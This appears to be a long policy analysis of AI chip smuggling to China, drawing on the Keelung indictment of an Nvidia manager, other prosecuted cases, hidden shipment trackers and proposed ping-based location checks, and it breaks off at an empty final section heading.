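Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced the indictment on 24 August 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), eight people face charges of breach of trust and forging documents, and a ninth faces charges in a related case about money taken from a distributor. Prosecutors want five-year sentences, the maximum, for four of the accused, including the Nvidia manager.

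According to *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026), the rules for B300 servers required buyers to be on an Nvidia whitelist and barred them from reselling the servers. Orders for eight or more also required a site visit.

Prosecutors say the buyer, a company called Flying Tiger, took control of a firm in Japan in February 2025 to use as a staging post, got onto the whitelist, and by July had joined in planning the exports. It claimed it would run 130 servers in a rented facility at a Chief Telecom data centre in Taiwan. At about 14 kW each, the servers would have needed 1.8 MW. The accused allegedly knew that the facility had neither the power nor the bandwidth for them.

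TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that the Nvidia manager and one of the Super Micro employees allegedly got through the site visit by taking "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and hiding that Flying Tiger had not leased enough space. SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* adds that the group used a fictitious lease. The manager then told his superiors by email that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order. Prosecutors also accuse him of concealing that Flying Tiger was short of money and that the payment came from Chinese companies.

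So the insiders did not need to recruit everyone on the visit. Colleagues who walked through a real data centre could honestly report that it existed. To discover the problem, they would have had to ask someone outside the scheme how much of the data centre Flying Tiger had rented.

Internal warnings are of little use if an employee who notices a problem can be paid to keep quiet. A second Super Micro employee allegedly worked out that the servers were going to China while they were being delivered. According to 王, the employee hinted at this to the colleague handling the order, who agreed to give him a share of the profits.

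There was plenty of money to share. Prosecutors put the illegal profit of Flying Tiger's head at $21,205,531, or about $287,000 for each server that reached China:

$21,205,531 / 74 ≈ $287,000

The table compares the two sets of checks.

| Check | English's orders | Flying Tiger's order |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's declaration | Signed certificates, allegedly false | End-user documents, allegedly false |
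| Seller's staff | Questioned the link to China | Two employees allegedly took part |
| Chipmaker's staff | Could not verify the end user | A manager reported that the check was complete |
| Site visit | None reported | Allegedly staged |
| Result | No servers delivered | 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China |

These are the prosecutors' claims, and the prosecutors also say the Nvidia manager has tried to shift the blame. Two of the people accused of taking money from the distributor, Albatron, have confessed and cooperated, according to 王. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia itself. Super Micro describes its two employees as former staff and says its cooperation with the authorities led to their arrest, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

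### Several reports, one lie

If BIS had run a registry in 2025 that required the seller, the chipmaker and the buyer each to confirm a sale, Super Micro would have reported 130 servers for Flying Tiger at Chief Telecom's data centre. Nvidia would have confirmed that its staff had visited the site, and Flying Tiger would have agreed with both. An official would have seen three matching reports, but if the indictment is right, all three relied on people in the same scheme.

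The advice to ask the landlord might have worked in the Super Micro case, but it is less reliable here because SETN lists Chief Telecom staff among those who allegedly colluded. BIS would have done better to ask for the electricity meter readings. Once 66 servers had arrived, they should have been drawing up to about 0.9 MW. If the facility's consumption had barely changed, it could not have been running them.

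The registry would have had one advantage that it lacked in the Malaysian cases, because Flying Tiger had promised to use the servers in Taiwan and any export would have contradicted that declaration. If the shipping papers had described the servers accurately and Taiwanese customs had checked the serial numbers against the registry, customs would have flagged a shipment to Indonesia before it left.

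SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* reports that the accused forged export documents to disguise where the goods came from. Those documents may have listed false serial numbers or none at all, which would have defeated a check against a registry. Even without a registry, customs officers noticed irregularities in the last shipment and stopped 56 servers bound for a company in Japan.

### Testing three servers

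Signatures from the chips would have been better evidence because the employees did not control the secret keys. Suppose that 74 of the 130 servers had gone and the other 56 were still in their racks. An inspector who chose three servers at random from the full list and asked them to prove their identity would have had a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − (56 / 130)³ ≈ 0.92

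That probably understates the chance. The 56 servers were on their way to Japan when customs stopped them, so they may never have been in the data centre. If none of the 130 was there, a single test would have been enough.

When servers are tested matters more than how many are tested. The visit prosecutors describe took place before the sale, when there were no chips to test, so attestation could not have helped. An identity inspection would have required a second visit after delivery.

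Super Micro delivered the servers in three batches, of 2, 64 and 64, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The Associated Press reports that 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The Indonesian and direct shipments total 66, the size of the first two batches combined. The other eight match what remained of the third batch after customs stopped 56. If this matching is right, and the first 66 had already left, an inspection before the third delivery would have found no servers on site. Super Micro could then have withheld the last 64, including the eight that got through.

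An inspection after the first delivery might have kept 72 of the 74 servers from being smuggled, but only if the first two were already missing. A smuggler who expected the inspection would have left them in place. That would have cost the smuggler about $574,000 in lost profit, at $287,000 a server, but secured a batch of 64 servers worth about $18 million in profit.

Super Micro could have made this harder by never delivering more servers than it had already tested at the site. To receive 64, Flying Tiger would then have needed 64 working machines in Taiwan and nearly a megawatt of power to run them. The rule would also have delayed deliveries to honest buyers, who would have objected.

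Insiders could still have interfered with an identity inspection. Someone at the seller could have warned Flying Tiger which machines the inspector would choose, removed missing servers from the list, or recorded them as returned for repair. To prevent this, as in the Super Micro case, an outsider would have had to choose the servers, this time from the factory's list. The inspector could have checked a server that was supposedly under repair by having it sign at the repair centre.

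The signatures also depend on Nvidia's certificates, and an employee with access to the system that issues them might be able to certify a false key. The indicted manager dealt with business partners, and nothing in the reported charges suggests that he had such access. But the protection lasts only as long as Nvidia denies the people who sell chips access to that system.

### A landmark server close to China

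A ping-based location check would not have required anyone to visit the data centre, so there would have been no tour for the insiders to stage. It would have been harder to interpret in Taiwan than in Malaysia, though, because China is so close. The nearest part of Fujian province is about 170 km from Taipei. To prove that a chip was not there, a landmark server in Taipei would have needed a signed reply within about 1.1 ms:

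2 × 170 km / 300 km per ms ≈ 1.1 ms

Even a chip in Taipei might miss that limit because of delays inside its server. A reply in 2 ms would have put the chip within 300 km, an area that covers most of Taiwan and part of the Fujian coast. That would still have ruled out Shanghai, nearly 700 km away, and Shenzhen, which is farther.

A landmark inside Chief Telecom's building could have produced much faster replies. But someone with access to the building might have tampered with it, which is a concern if the landlord's staff were involved.

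As in the other cases, the servers in China would probably not have replied. If each chip had been required to reply within 60 days, and Super Micro had held back each batch until the chips in the previous one had replied, the first 64 missing servers would have blocked delivery of the last 64. But if the list of overdue chips had gone to the Super Micro employee who handled the order, he could have made up an excuse, and a colleague who saw the list might have asked for a share of the money.

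### Who should keep the records

The two cases make it hard to trust either the seller or the chipmaker alone to check buyers. Super Micro was probably the seller that questioned English's email, but its employees allegedly helped Flying Tiger. Nvidia probably tried and failed to verify English's Thai customer, but its manager allegedly vouched for Flying Tiger's data centre. At both companies, the quality of the check depended on who handled the order.

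Asking both companies is better than asking one, provided their staff work independently. In Taiwan they allegedly did not, and several other firms were involved too. A second signature adds little when the signers arrange sales together, because they can all profit from the same false statement.

Nvidia responded by removing more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, according to TNW. That leaves fewer buyers to watch, but Flying Tiger was on the list, and a dishonest employee can still vouch for one of the remaining companies. Nvidia also has an interest in how these cases turn out. SETN cites foreign media reports that Nvidia privately sought help from Taiwanese officials, though the Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about it.

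BIS earns nothing from a sale, so it is a better place to send an overdue list. But moving the registry to BIS would not have corrected the entry for Flying Tiger, because BIS would have received the same false reports. It would have had to collect its own evidence, which in Taiwan would have required the government's help.

CSET wants a third party to run the landmark servers and suggests that regulators at first let each responsible company choose how to verify locations, so that the industry can test different methods. The Keelung case is a reason to limit that choice, because a company could choose visits by its own staff, the method that allegedly failed there. It would be safer to let companies experiment with the technology but require that an outsider choose which chips to test and receive the results.

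An outside verifier can also be corrupt. A seller that hires and pays the verifier can replace one who finds too many missing servers, or pick a "friendly" one from the start, as Chang allegedly did. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning the verifier itself and charging the industry a common fee.

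## How were the schemes found, and would a tracking alert have come sooner?

An anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation, and customs officers in Taiwan noticed irregularities in a shipment. No registry or location check was in place to raise an alarm, so investigators relied mostly on people and paperwork.

If every server had been required to send a signed reply within 60 days of delivery, BIS would have received an alert before the first dated official action in most of the cases. The lead would have ranged from a month to more than two years. But in several cases someone was suspicious long before the authorities acted, and an alert alone would not have shortened that delay.

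### What first drew investigators

Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. He did not say when the tip arrived. Police had done some investigating before the raids of 26 February 2025.

The first dated action in the Houston case was on 24 February 2025, when BIS agents stopped and held 32 of Hsu's baseboards in Atlanta. In their affidavits, BIS agents Fox and O'Neill do not explain what led to that stop, and both state that they have left out some of what they know.

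It is clearer how agents reached the relabelling warehouse. On 10 May 2025 they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased it. The representative had watched the so-called engineers at work, seen Nvidia's name on the goods and taken photographs. Agents learned that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and another 26 were on the way. On 28 May an employee of Yuan's company, whom agents had approached, told them about the A100s in its Virginia office. The next day agents arrested one of the relabelling workers for entering the country illegally. He said he had done the job four or five times and suspected "it was not a good thing", because he had seen videos about the export restrictions.

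In this part of the investigation, agents did not search the New York shipping company's export filings until May, when they found "adapter" shipments going back to 12 March. The filings had been in a government database for two months.

In announcing the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice did not say what first drew investigators to Company-1. Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts early enough to hold shipments and begin audits, but it is unclear whether they told the government. The first official step with a date is the Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025. It may have followed a suspicion or been routine, since BIS regularly checks on foreign buyers. Investigators also obtained encrypted messages and the camera footage of men preparing dummy servers, but the announcement gives no date for either discovery. Super Micro's independent directors opened their own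 formal investigation only after the indictment, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*.

Prosecutors named no trigger when they announced the Tampa charges. In the Los Angeles case, agents found incriminating messages when they searched ALX's office, but they must have had some earlier reason to search it. A co-conspirator in the Earthmade case allegedly told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone to a buyer based in China, but that statement may not have started the investigation. For Megaspeed, the US government has cited suspicious activity that the Commerce Department noticed in 2024.

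The Georgia case began, at least on the seller's side, when the seller asked questions. The seller put English's order on hold in February 2024, and prosecutors charged English and two others in March 2026.

### The trackers hidden in server shipments

US authorities did use one form of location tracking in these years. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), a Reuters report from August 2025, cites two people with direct knowledge who said officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. The officials used them only in shipments under investigation that they thought were likely to end up in China. Reuters could not find out how often this happened or when it started.

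Five other people, all involved in the supply of AI servers, knew of trackers shipped with Dell and Super Micro servers, usually in the packaging. Two of the five described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Another had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some of them about the size of a smartphone. The five did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route.

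One of Reuters' sources said that agents sometimes install a tracker with administrative approval and sometimes ask a judge for a warrant, which makes it easier to use the information as evidence. The method dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* argues that the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent, and cites the 2012 Supreme Court ruling in *United States v. Jones*. But that case concerned a device on a suspect's car, and customs officers have wider powers over goods leaving the country, so the rule for export shipments may be looser.

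Reuters did not report where any tracked shipment ended up. Earlier in 2025 it had reported that the United States had traced organised smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but it could not tell whether trackers had helped. Trackers may have helped to open one of the cases above, but nothing on record shows that they did.

Some smugglers knew that servers might contain trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for them. In the Los Angeles case, an affidavit describes a message to Shiwei Yang, one of the two defendants, about servers containing H200s. The sender, whose name is redacted, warned her that there might be a tracker and wrote, "you must look for it carefully". The message does not show whether there was one.

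A hidden tracker works in almost the opposite way to a check built into the chip:

| | Hidden tracker | Ping-based location check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A few shipments that officials already suspect | Every chip the rule applies to |
| When it works | In transit and storage, while its battery lasts | When the server has power and a network connection |
| What it locates | The device, and anything still attached to it | The chip that signs the reply |
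| What the holder knows | Nothing, unless someone finds the device | That the check exists and how to block it |
| Simplest way to defeat it | Remove it or change the box | Never reply |

In the Super Micro case, a tracker would have gone to China only if it had been inside a server. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind even if nobody had looked for it. If the smugglers had then put a replica in the original box, the tracker would have correctly shown that the box was still in Southeast Asia.

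Buyers may also react differently to the two methods, because a built-in check affects all of them, while most will never receive a shipment with a hidden tracker. The version of the Chip Security Act that House members introduced in May 2025 would have required chip companies to include location technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Two months later, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its chips. Nvidia denies that its chips have any, and told Tom's Hardware that it does not install secret trackers.

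### When a 60-day alert would have come

The dates below assume that a rule already required the GPUs in every server to send a signed reply to a landmark server within 60 days of delivery. They also assume that the diverted servers never replied, that the smugglers did not meet the deadline by switching them on briefly before diverting them, and that BIS received the list of overdue servers. Where the delivery date is unknown, the table uses the start of the alleged exports, resales or payments.

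| Case | Starting date used | First alert | First dated official action | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, 2024 deliveries | By 31 December 2024 | By 1 March 2025 | Commerce inspection, December 2025 | At least 9 months |
| Super Micro, spring 2025 | Mid-May 2025 | Mid-July 2025 | Commerce inspection, December 2025 | About 5 months |
| Singapore | May 2024 | By 30 July 2024 | Raids, 26 February 2025 | About 7 months |
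| Houston | By 25 November 2024 | By 24 January 2025 | Atlanta stop, 24 February 2025 | 1 month |
| Tampa | October 2024 | By 30 December 2024 | Charges, November 2025 | About 11 months |
| Los Angeles (ALX) | October 2022 | By 30 December 2022 | Arrests, 2 August 2025 | 31 months |
| Earthmade | January 2024 | By 31 March 2024 | Arrest, 1 October 2026 | 30 months |
| Megaspeed, Blackwell chips | June 2025 | August 2025 | Investigation opened in 2024 | None |

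How much sooner a tracking alert would have come depends heavily on which event it is compared with. For the Super Micro servers diverted by mid-May 2025, an alert would have come in mid-July, eight months before the indictment of 17 March 2026, five months before the Commerce inspection, and about a month before the company's own audit in August. Alerts on other servers could have come much sooner. According to AsiaOne, the indictment dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023, and Company-1 was buying servers in 2024.

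Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) gives the arrest date for ALX's owners. The 31 months for ALX is an upper limit because Nvidia's H100 was only just reaching customers in October 2022, so the company's first shipments may have held older GPUs that could not sign a reply. The same problem affects the A100s in the Tampa case. Law enforcement also stopped two exports in that case before anyone was charged, so investigators were at work earlier than the table suggests.

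Prosecutors in Taiwan say the buyer was planning the exports by July 2025. If the first two servers arrived that month, their deadline would have passed by the end of September, 11 months before the indictment. Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers before the indictment, so a tracking alert's actual lead would have been shorter.

### How much was still to be shipped

An early alert is useful only while the smugglers are still shipping. The first alert about Earthmade would have come 30 months before its owner's arrest, but the indictment covers only 2023 and 2024. The alert would probably have been useful only for the first seven of those months, from April to October 2024, when Malaysian shipping companies were allegedly still paying Earthmade.

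| Case | Shipped or sold before the alert | Still to come | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, alert by 1 March 2025 | Not public | At least $510 million | Some 2024 deliveries had already gone to China |
| Super Micro, alert in mid-July 2025 | At least $510 million | Not public | None |
| Singapore | About $30 million | About $70 million | Sales at a steady pace |
| Houston | $10.8 million | Up to $150 million | Hsu's $160.8 million total includes the first order |
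| Tampa | Half of the 400 A100s, perhaps all | The rest | Two exports of equal size |
| Los Angeles (ALX) | 2 of 21 shipments | 19 of 21 shipments | Shipments evenly spaced |
| Earthmade | About $53 million | About $123 million | Steady sales from January to October 2024 |

The Singapore figures come from the 917 servers that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly bought over ten months. If the pace was steady, three months of sales had gone through by the end of July 2024:

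917 × 3 / 10 ≈ 275

That left about 640 servers. Police put the whole purchase at more than $100 million, so roughly $70 million of it was still ahead.

The $150 million in the Houston row is the amount Hsu agreed to spend, but he paid only $53 million. If that covered the first order in full and the deposit on the second, he paid about $40 million of it after the alert date.

### How the deadline changes the result

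The 60-day deadline is arbitrary, and in the Houston case a different deadline would have changed what BIS could do. The records in that case date each step precisely enough to compare three deadlines.

The first 60 baseboards left for Singapore on 25 November 2024. The Wire China reports that Fortune Global wired Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and that two days later he paid the same sum to Lenovo as a deposit on the second order. That order was for 2,400 GPUs, in three transactions.

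| Deadline for the first reply | Latest date of the alert | Stage of the second order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 December 2024 | Three weeks before the money for the deposit arrived |
| 60 days | 24 January 2025 | One week after Hsu paid the deposit |
| 90 days | 23 February 2025 | One day before agents stopped the first part in Atlanta |

With a 30-day deadline, Lenovo could have refused the order before taking any money, but a larger number of honest buyers would also have been listed. With a 90-day deadline, the alert would have added almost nothing to what BIS already had.

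Even the 60-day alert would have been too slow for the GPUs that Hao Global arranged to collect from Lenovo on 14 March. It was due on 13 May, the day BIS removed the goods from the New Jersey warehouse. In the week that the "adapter" filings began, a bill of lading listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" units. Someone who searched the shipping documents in March could have found the scheme two months before the alert was due.

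### When suspicion didn't stop the shipments

Lenovo released more GPUs to Hsu's company even after the Atlanta stop. Company-1's orders allegedly went through after Super Micro's compliance staff had held them. Megaspeed was still importing Nvidia chips after June 2025, though the Commerce Department had been investigating it since 2024.

An overdue list would have given officials another reason for suspicion in each of these cases, but they or the seller already had one. It would have helped more in Singapore, where the police say they learned of the alleged fraud from a stranger. It may also have helped more in the ALX case, if nobody noticed the company's shipments in its first two years.

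Part of the delay is the time prosecutors need to prove that a person knew the export was illegal. In the Houston case, Yuan was arrested on 28 November 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, nine months after the Atlanta stop. Stopping sales requires much less evidence. Without charging anyone, BIS can notify a seller that further shipments to a particular buyer require a licence. The months in the table are useful only if BIS uses them to send such notices.

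The alert would also have to go to BIS first, so that BIS could decide when to contact the registered buyer. After agents took the New Jersey pallets, the owners spent two weeks trying to buy them back from a supposed thief. They sent inspectors, whose names led agents to Yuan's company. If an automatic notice had told the registered buyer that the government was asking about its GPUs, the owners might have abandoned them.

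### What an earlier alert could not have undone

By mid-July 2025, the $510 million of Super Micro servers had been in China for about two months. The overdue list would have shown Company-1 as the last declared holder but no Chinese addresses, so investigators would still have had to find out who had the machines. BIS also could not have switched the servers off remotely.

The hidden customer can also use the hardware both before and after the deadline. According to the Tampa indictment, as quoted in Fortune (2025), China's military wanted such chips for purposes that included designing and testing weapons. No public evidence shows that Janford's A100s went to the military. But any laboratory that received GPUs in October 2024 could have used them for weeks before the first one was overdue.

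An early alert might even have left prosecutors with less evidence. The footage of Sun with the dummy servers exists because he and another broker allegedly prepared for the December inspection. If BIS had cut off Company-1 in July, the brokers might have moved to another front company without facing an inspection.

BIS could have reduced that risk by letting one more small delivery go ahead with trackers hidden inside the servers. At $250,000 a server, a delivery of ten would have put $2.5 million of hardware at risk, about 0.5% of what went to China that spring. If the smugglers had missed even one tracker, investigators would have learned where the servers went after the warehouse.

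## Do the caught cases show what tracking would do to smuggling as a whole?

The date an alert would have reached BIS in the Super Micro or Earthmade case is evidence about smuggling in general only if the schemes investigators found resemble the ones they missed, and if smugglers who know about the tracking would behave as they did without it.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The prosecuted cases probably cover between a tenth and a quarter of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, and the Super Micro case accounts for most of those. Smugglers also appear to have changed their methods when they faced new checks. Tracking would probably have done the most damage to large buyers who kept ordering for months, and the least to people who made one small deal and disappeared.

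### How many chips reach China

No official count of smuggled chips is public. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he gave no number, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The available estimates come from outside researchers.

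One way to estimate total smuggling is to look at sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal and sellers advertise. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400. Together, the listings implied roughly 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. To estimate a year's smuggling, CNAS multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell.

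Epoch AI used a similar method for one half of its April 2026 estimate. For the other half, it added up the chips that went missing according to indictments and journalists, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered schemes. For the last step, which matters most, Epoch assumes that about 25 per cent of smuggling has been discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

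The table compares Epoch's results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The brackets show 90 per cent ranges.

| Year | Earlier estimate, in chips | Epoch AI, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

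The estimates are closer to each other than their ranges suggest, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

Epoch also converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Its central estimate through 2025 is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be fair when smuggling is compared with Nvidia's sales, but it understates how much smuggling adds to China's supply.

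### What share the prosecuted cases cover

Prosecutors usually give values in dollars, so comparing the cases with these estimates requires a price. At $250,000 for an eight-GPU server, the price assumed earlier for Super Micro, each GPU costs $31,250:

$2.5 billion / $31,250 = 80,000 GPUs

The high count below includes every GPU that the accused allegedly diverted or resold. The low count halves the Super Micro figure, because the indictment says only that "most" of the servers went to China. It also leaves out the Singapore case, because the authorities there have not named a final destination.

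| Case | Basis | High count | Low count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion at $31,250 per GPU | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Singapore | $390 million at $25,000 per GPU, the price Epoch AI uses | 15,600 | 0 |
| Earthmade | $300 million at $281,000 per server | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Houston | Epoch AI's figure, from the plea deal | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| Los Angeles (ALX) | Epoch AI's estimate, or $30 million at $281,000 per server | 1,600 | 850 |
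| Keelung | 74 servers | 592 | 592 |
| Tampa | Completed exports only | 400 | 400 |
| Total | | About 108,000 | About 52,000 |

Set against Epoch's central estimate of 466,000 chips, the cases cover between 11 and 23 per cent:

52,000 / 466,000 ≈ 11%

108,000 / 466,000 ≈ 23%

Using the ends of Epoch's range instead gives shares of 5 and 51 per cent. These figures are probably a little too high, because Earthmade and ALX allegedly exported some of their chips before 2024.

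This calculation is partly circular. Epoch built half of its estimate by taking many of the same cases and assuming that they were about a quarter of the total, so a result of roughly a quarter is not surprising. The half based on Chinese sellers avoids this problem. It gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the high count is about 169,000 in the same unit, or 24 per cent of that estimate. But the range for that half is even wider, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the share could be anywhere between 7 and 73 per cent.

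The share also depends heavily on a single indictment. In February 2026, before prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro charges, the known cases added up to about 19,000 GPUs, or 4 per cent. If prosecutors charged Megaspeed and proved that 50,000 of its chips had gone to China, the high figure would rise from 23 to 34 per cent. Because one new case can change the share this much, the known cases are a weak guide to the rest of the smuggling.

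Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on indictments or advertisements. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. A Chinese importer has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, whereas a smuggler has every reason to hide them from Malaysia's. If the whole difference were AI servers, it would represent about 102,000 GPUs:

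$3.2 billion / $31,250 ≈ 102,000

The four cases with alleged routes through Malaysia (Singapore, Earthmade, ALX and Tampa) account for about 26,000 GPUs, roughly a quarter of that. The Super Micro servers are probably not part of the gap if Bloomberg's sources are right that Company-1 is in Thailand. But some of the gap may not come from smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. China could therefore record a Malaysian-made server sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong.

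### Which schemes rarely reach a court

American prosecutors need someone they can charge, and in every US case at least one of the accused lived or did business in the United States. If a Malaysian reseller sells to a broker in Shenzhen, US law still applies to the chips, but there may be nobody for American police to arrest. Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases for fraud and forged documents. No comparable prosecution in Malaysia is publicly known, although most of the routes pass through it.

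Small deals are another gap. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or about the price of one eight-GPU server. An alert 60 days after delivery would not have stopped a scheme of only one server.

Some Chinese companies probably arrange their own smuggling. Epoch assumes that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass the brokers who advertise in China. A company that buys through its own shell company involves fewer outsiders, and outsiders helped to expose the schemes in Singapore and Houston.

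Recent schemes are also missing from the caught cases. Police arrested Earthmade's owner in October 2026 over exports from 2023 and 2024. If that delay is typical, most smuggling from 2026 will not reach court until 2028.

It is hard to say whether the known cases overstate or understate how useful tracking would be overall. They make tracking look better than it would be because large buyers produce long lists of overdue chips and need an implausible amount of electricity. But investigators found these schemes without tracking, so the record leaves out the schemes where an alert would be most valuable, those that no informant, customs officer or compliance department ever noticed.

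The effect of tracking on smuggling as a whole depends heavily on where small sellers get their chips. Epoch cannot tell how many resell hardware from a few big schemes and how many have their own sources. If most resell chips from operations like Company-1, cutting off the big buyers would leave them with little to sell. Otherwise, small-scale smuggling would continue even if tracking stopped every large front company.

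### What smugglers would do about it

The Houston case suggests that smugglers may adapt quickly. BIS agents stopped Hsu's misdescribed shipment in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, and export filings for relabelled "adapters" began 16 days later, on 12 March. The affidavits do not say that the stop caused the relabelling, but the timing is consistent with it. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly responded to audits by building thousands of replicas. Smugglers who adapt in these ways would be unlikely to ignore a tracking system that their suppliers had told them about.

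A buyer could keep the chips offline, where they cannot respond to a ping. The chips would still work, so a laboratory with its own engineers would lose little beyond online support and easier updates. A cloud company would lose much more, because its customers need to reach the machines from outside. The chips would also be listed as overdue, and their registered owner would have to explain why. Some honest data centres stay offline for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, suggests on-site audits for them, so a smuggler who gave security as the reason would risk an inspection.

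Older chips that lack the necessary features would avoid the problem altogether, but they are slower. By TPP, it takes a little over three A100s to match an H100. At 6.5 kW for an A100 server and 10 kW for an H100 server, the older chips would use about twice as much electricity for the same work:

3.2 × 6.5 kW ≈ 21 kW

The supply of old chips is also limited. If buyers in China all wanted GPUs without tracking, those GPUs would become more expensive and tracked ones would resell for less, so smugglers who deal in the newest models would earn less.

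Interfering with the check is harder. James Petrie, a compute security specialist, told AI Frontiers that extracting a chip's secret key would take highly specialised tools. A failed attempt could ruin a chip worth $30,000, and an update from the manufacturer could undo a successful one. Still, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, treats key theft by someone with physical access as a real possibility. The paper proposes recognising each GPU by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and its prototype identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests.

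Smugglers make enough profit to pay for ways around the check. Epoch says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup of $125,000 to $250,000 on a $250,000 server. If avoiding the check cost $1,000 per GPU, a purely hypothetical figure, the total for an eight-GPU server would be $8,000, or between 3 and 6 per cent of the markup, which would deter few smugglers.

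Losing a buyer that took months to set up would hurt more. Company-1 bought about 10,000 servers in two years, or roughly 830 in an average 60-day period. If BIS had cut off each front company when its first chips became overdue, the brokers would have needed about 12 of them in succession:

10,000 / 830 ≈ 12

Each one would also have needed a seller willing to take a very large first order from an unknown customer. The brokers might have managed two or three. They might instead have stopped shipping servers and rented them in Southeast Asia, where every chip would pass its location check. Or their customers might have settled for H200s, which China can now buy legally with a US licence, although Blackwell chips are much better and still banned.

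### What CSET concludes

CSET's September 2026 report supports tracking with large reservations. It concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise costs for smugglers, at a feasible price. It also finds "significant shortcomings" that reduce the net value of the checks, and says these have received too little attention in the debate.

Co-author Jacob Feldgoise described the reasoning in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million combinations of circumstances, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

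That is a strong result about which method to prefer, but it does not show how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise says the added costs could deter some smugglers, but that the number is "unknowable". He argues that enforcement should aim to find and break up large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling is impossible. The known cases fit that goal fairly well, because pings would have been slow or useless against single shipments but could have cut short the purchases by Company-1, ALX and Earthmade.

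The quality of the leads would depend on how much smuggling there is. Suppose a rule covers 2 million GPUs abroad, 5 per cent of those held by honest owners miss a deadline, and smuggled ones never reply. If 280,000 are smuggled, which is Epoch's central estimate for 2025, the overdue list would contain 366,000 GPUs, about three-quarters of them smuggled. If only 20,000 are smuggled, the list would contain 119,000, and five out of six would belong to honest owners with construction delays or network faults. Sorting the list by buyer would help in either case, because one company with 10,000 overdue GPUs is a better lead than 1,000 companies with ten each.

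### The objections to mandatory tracking

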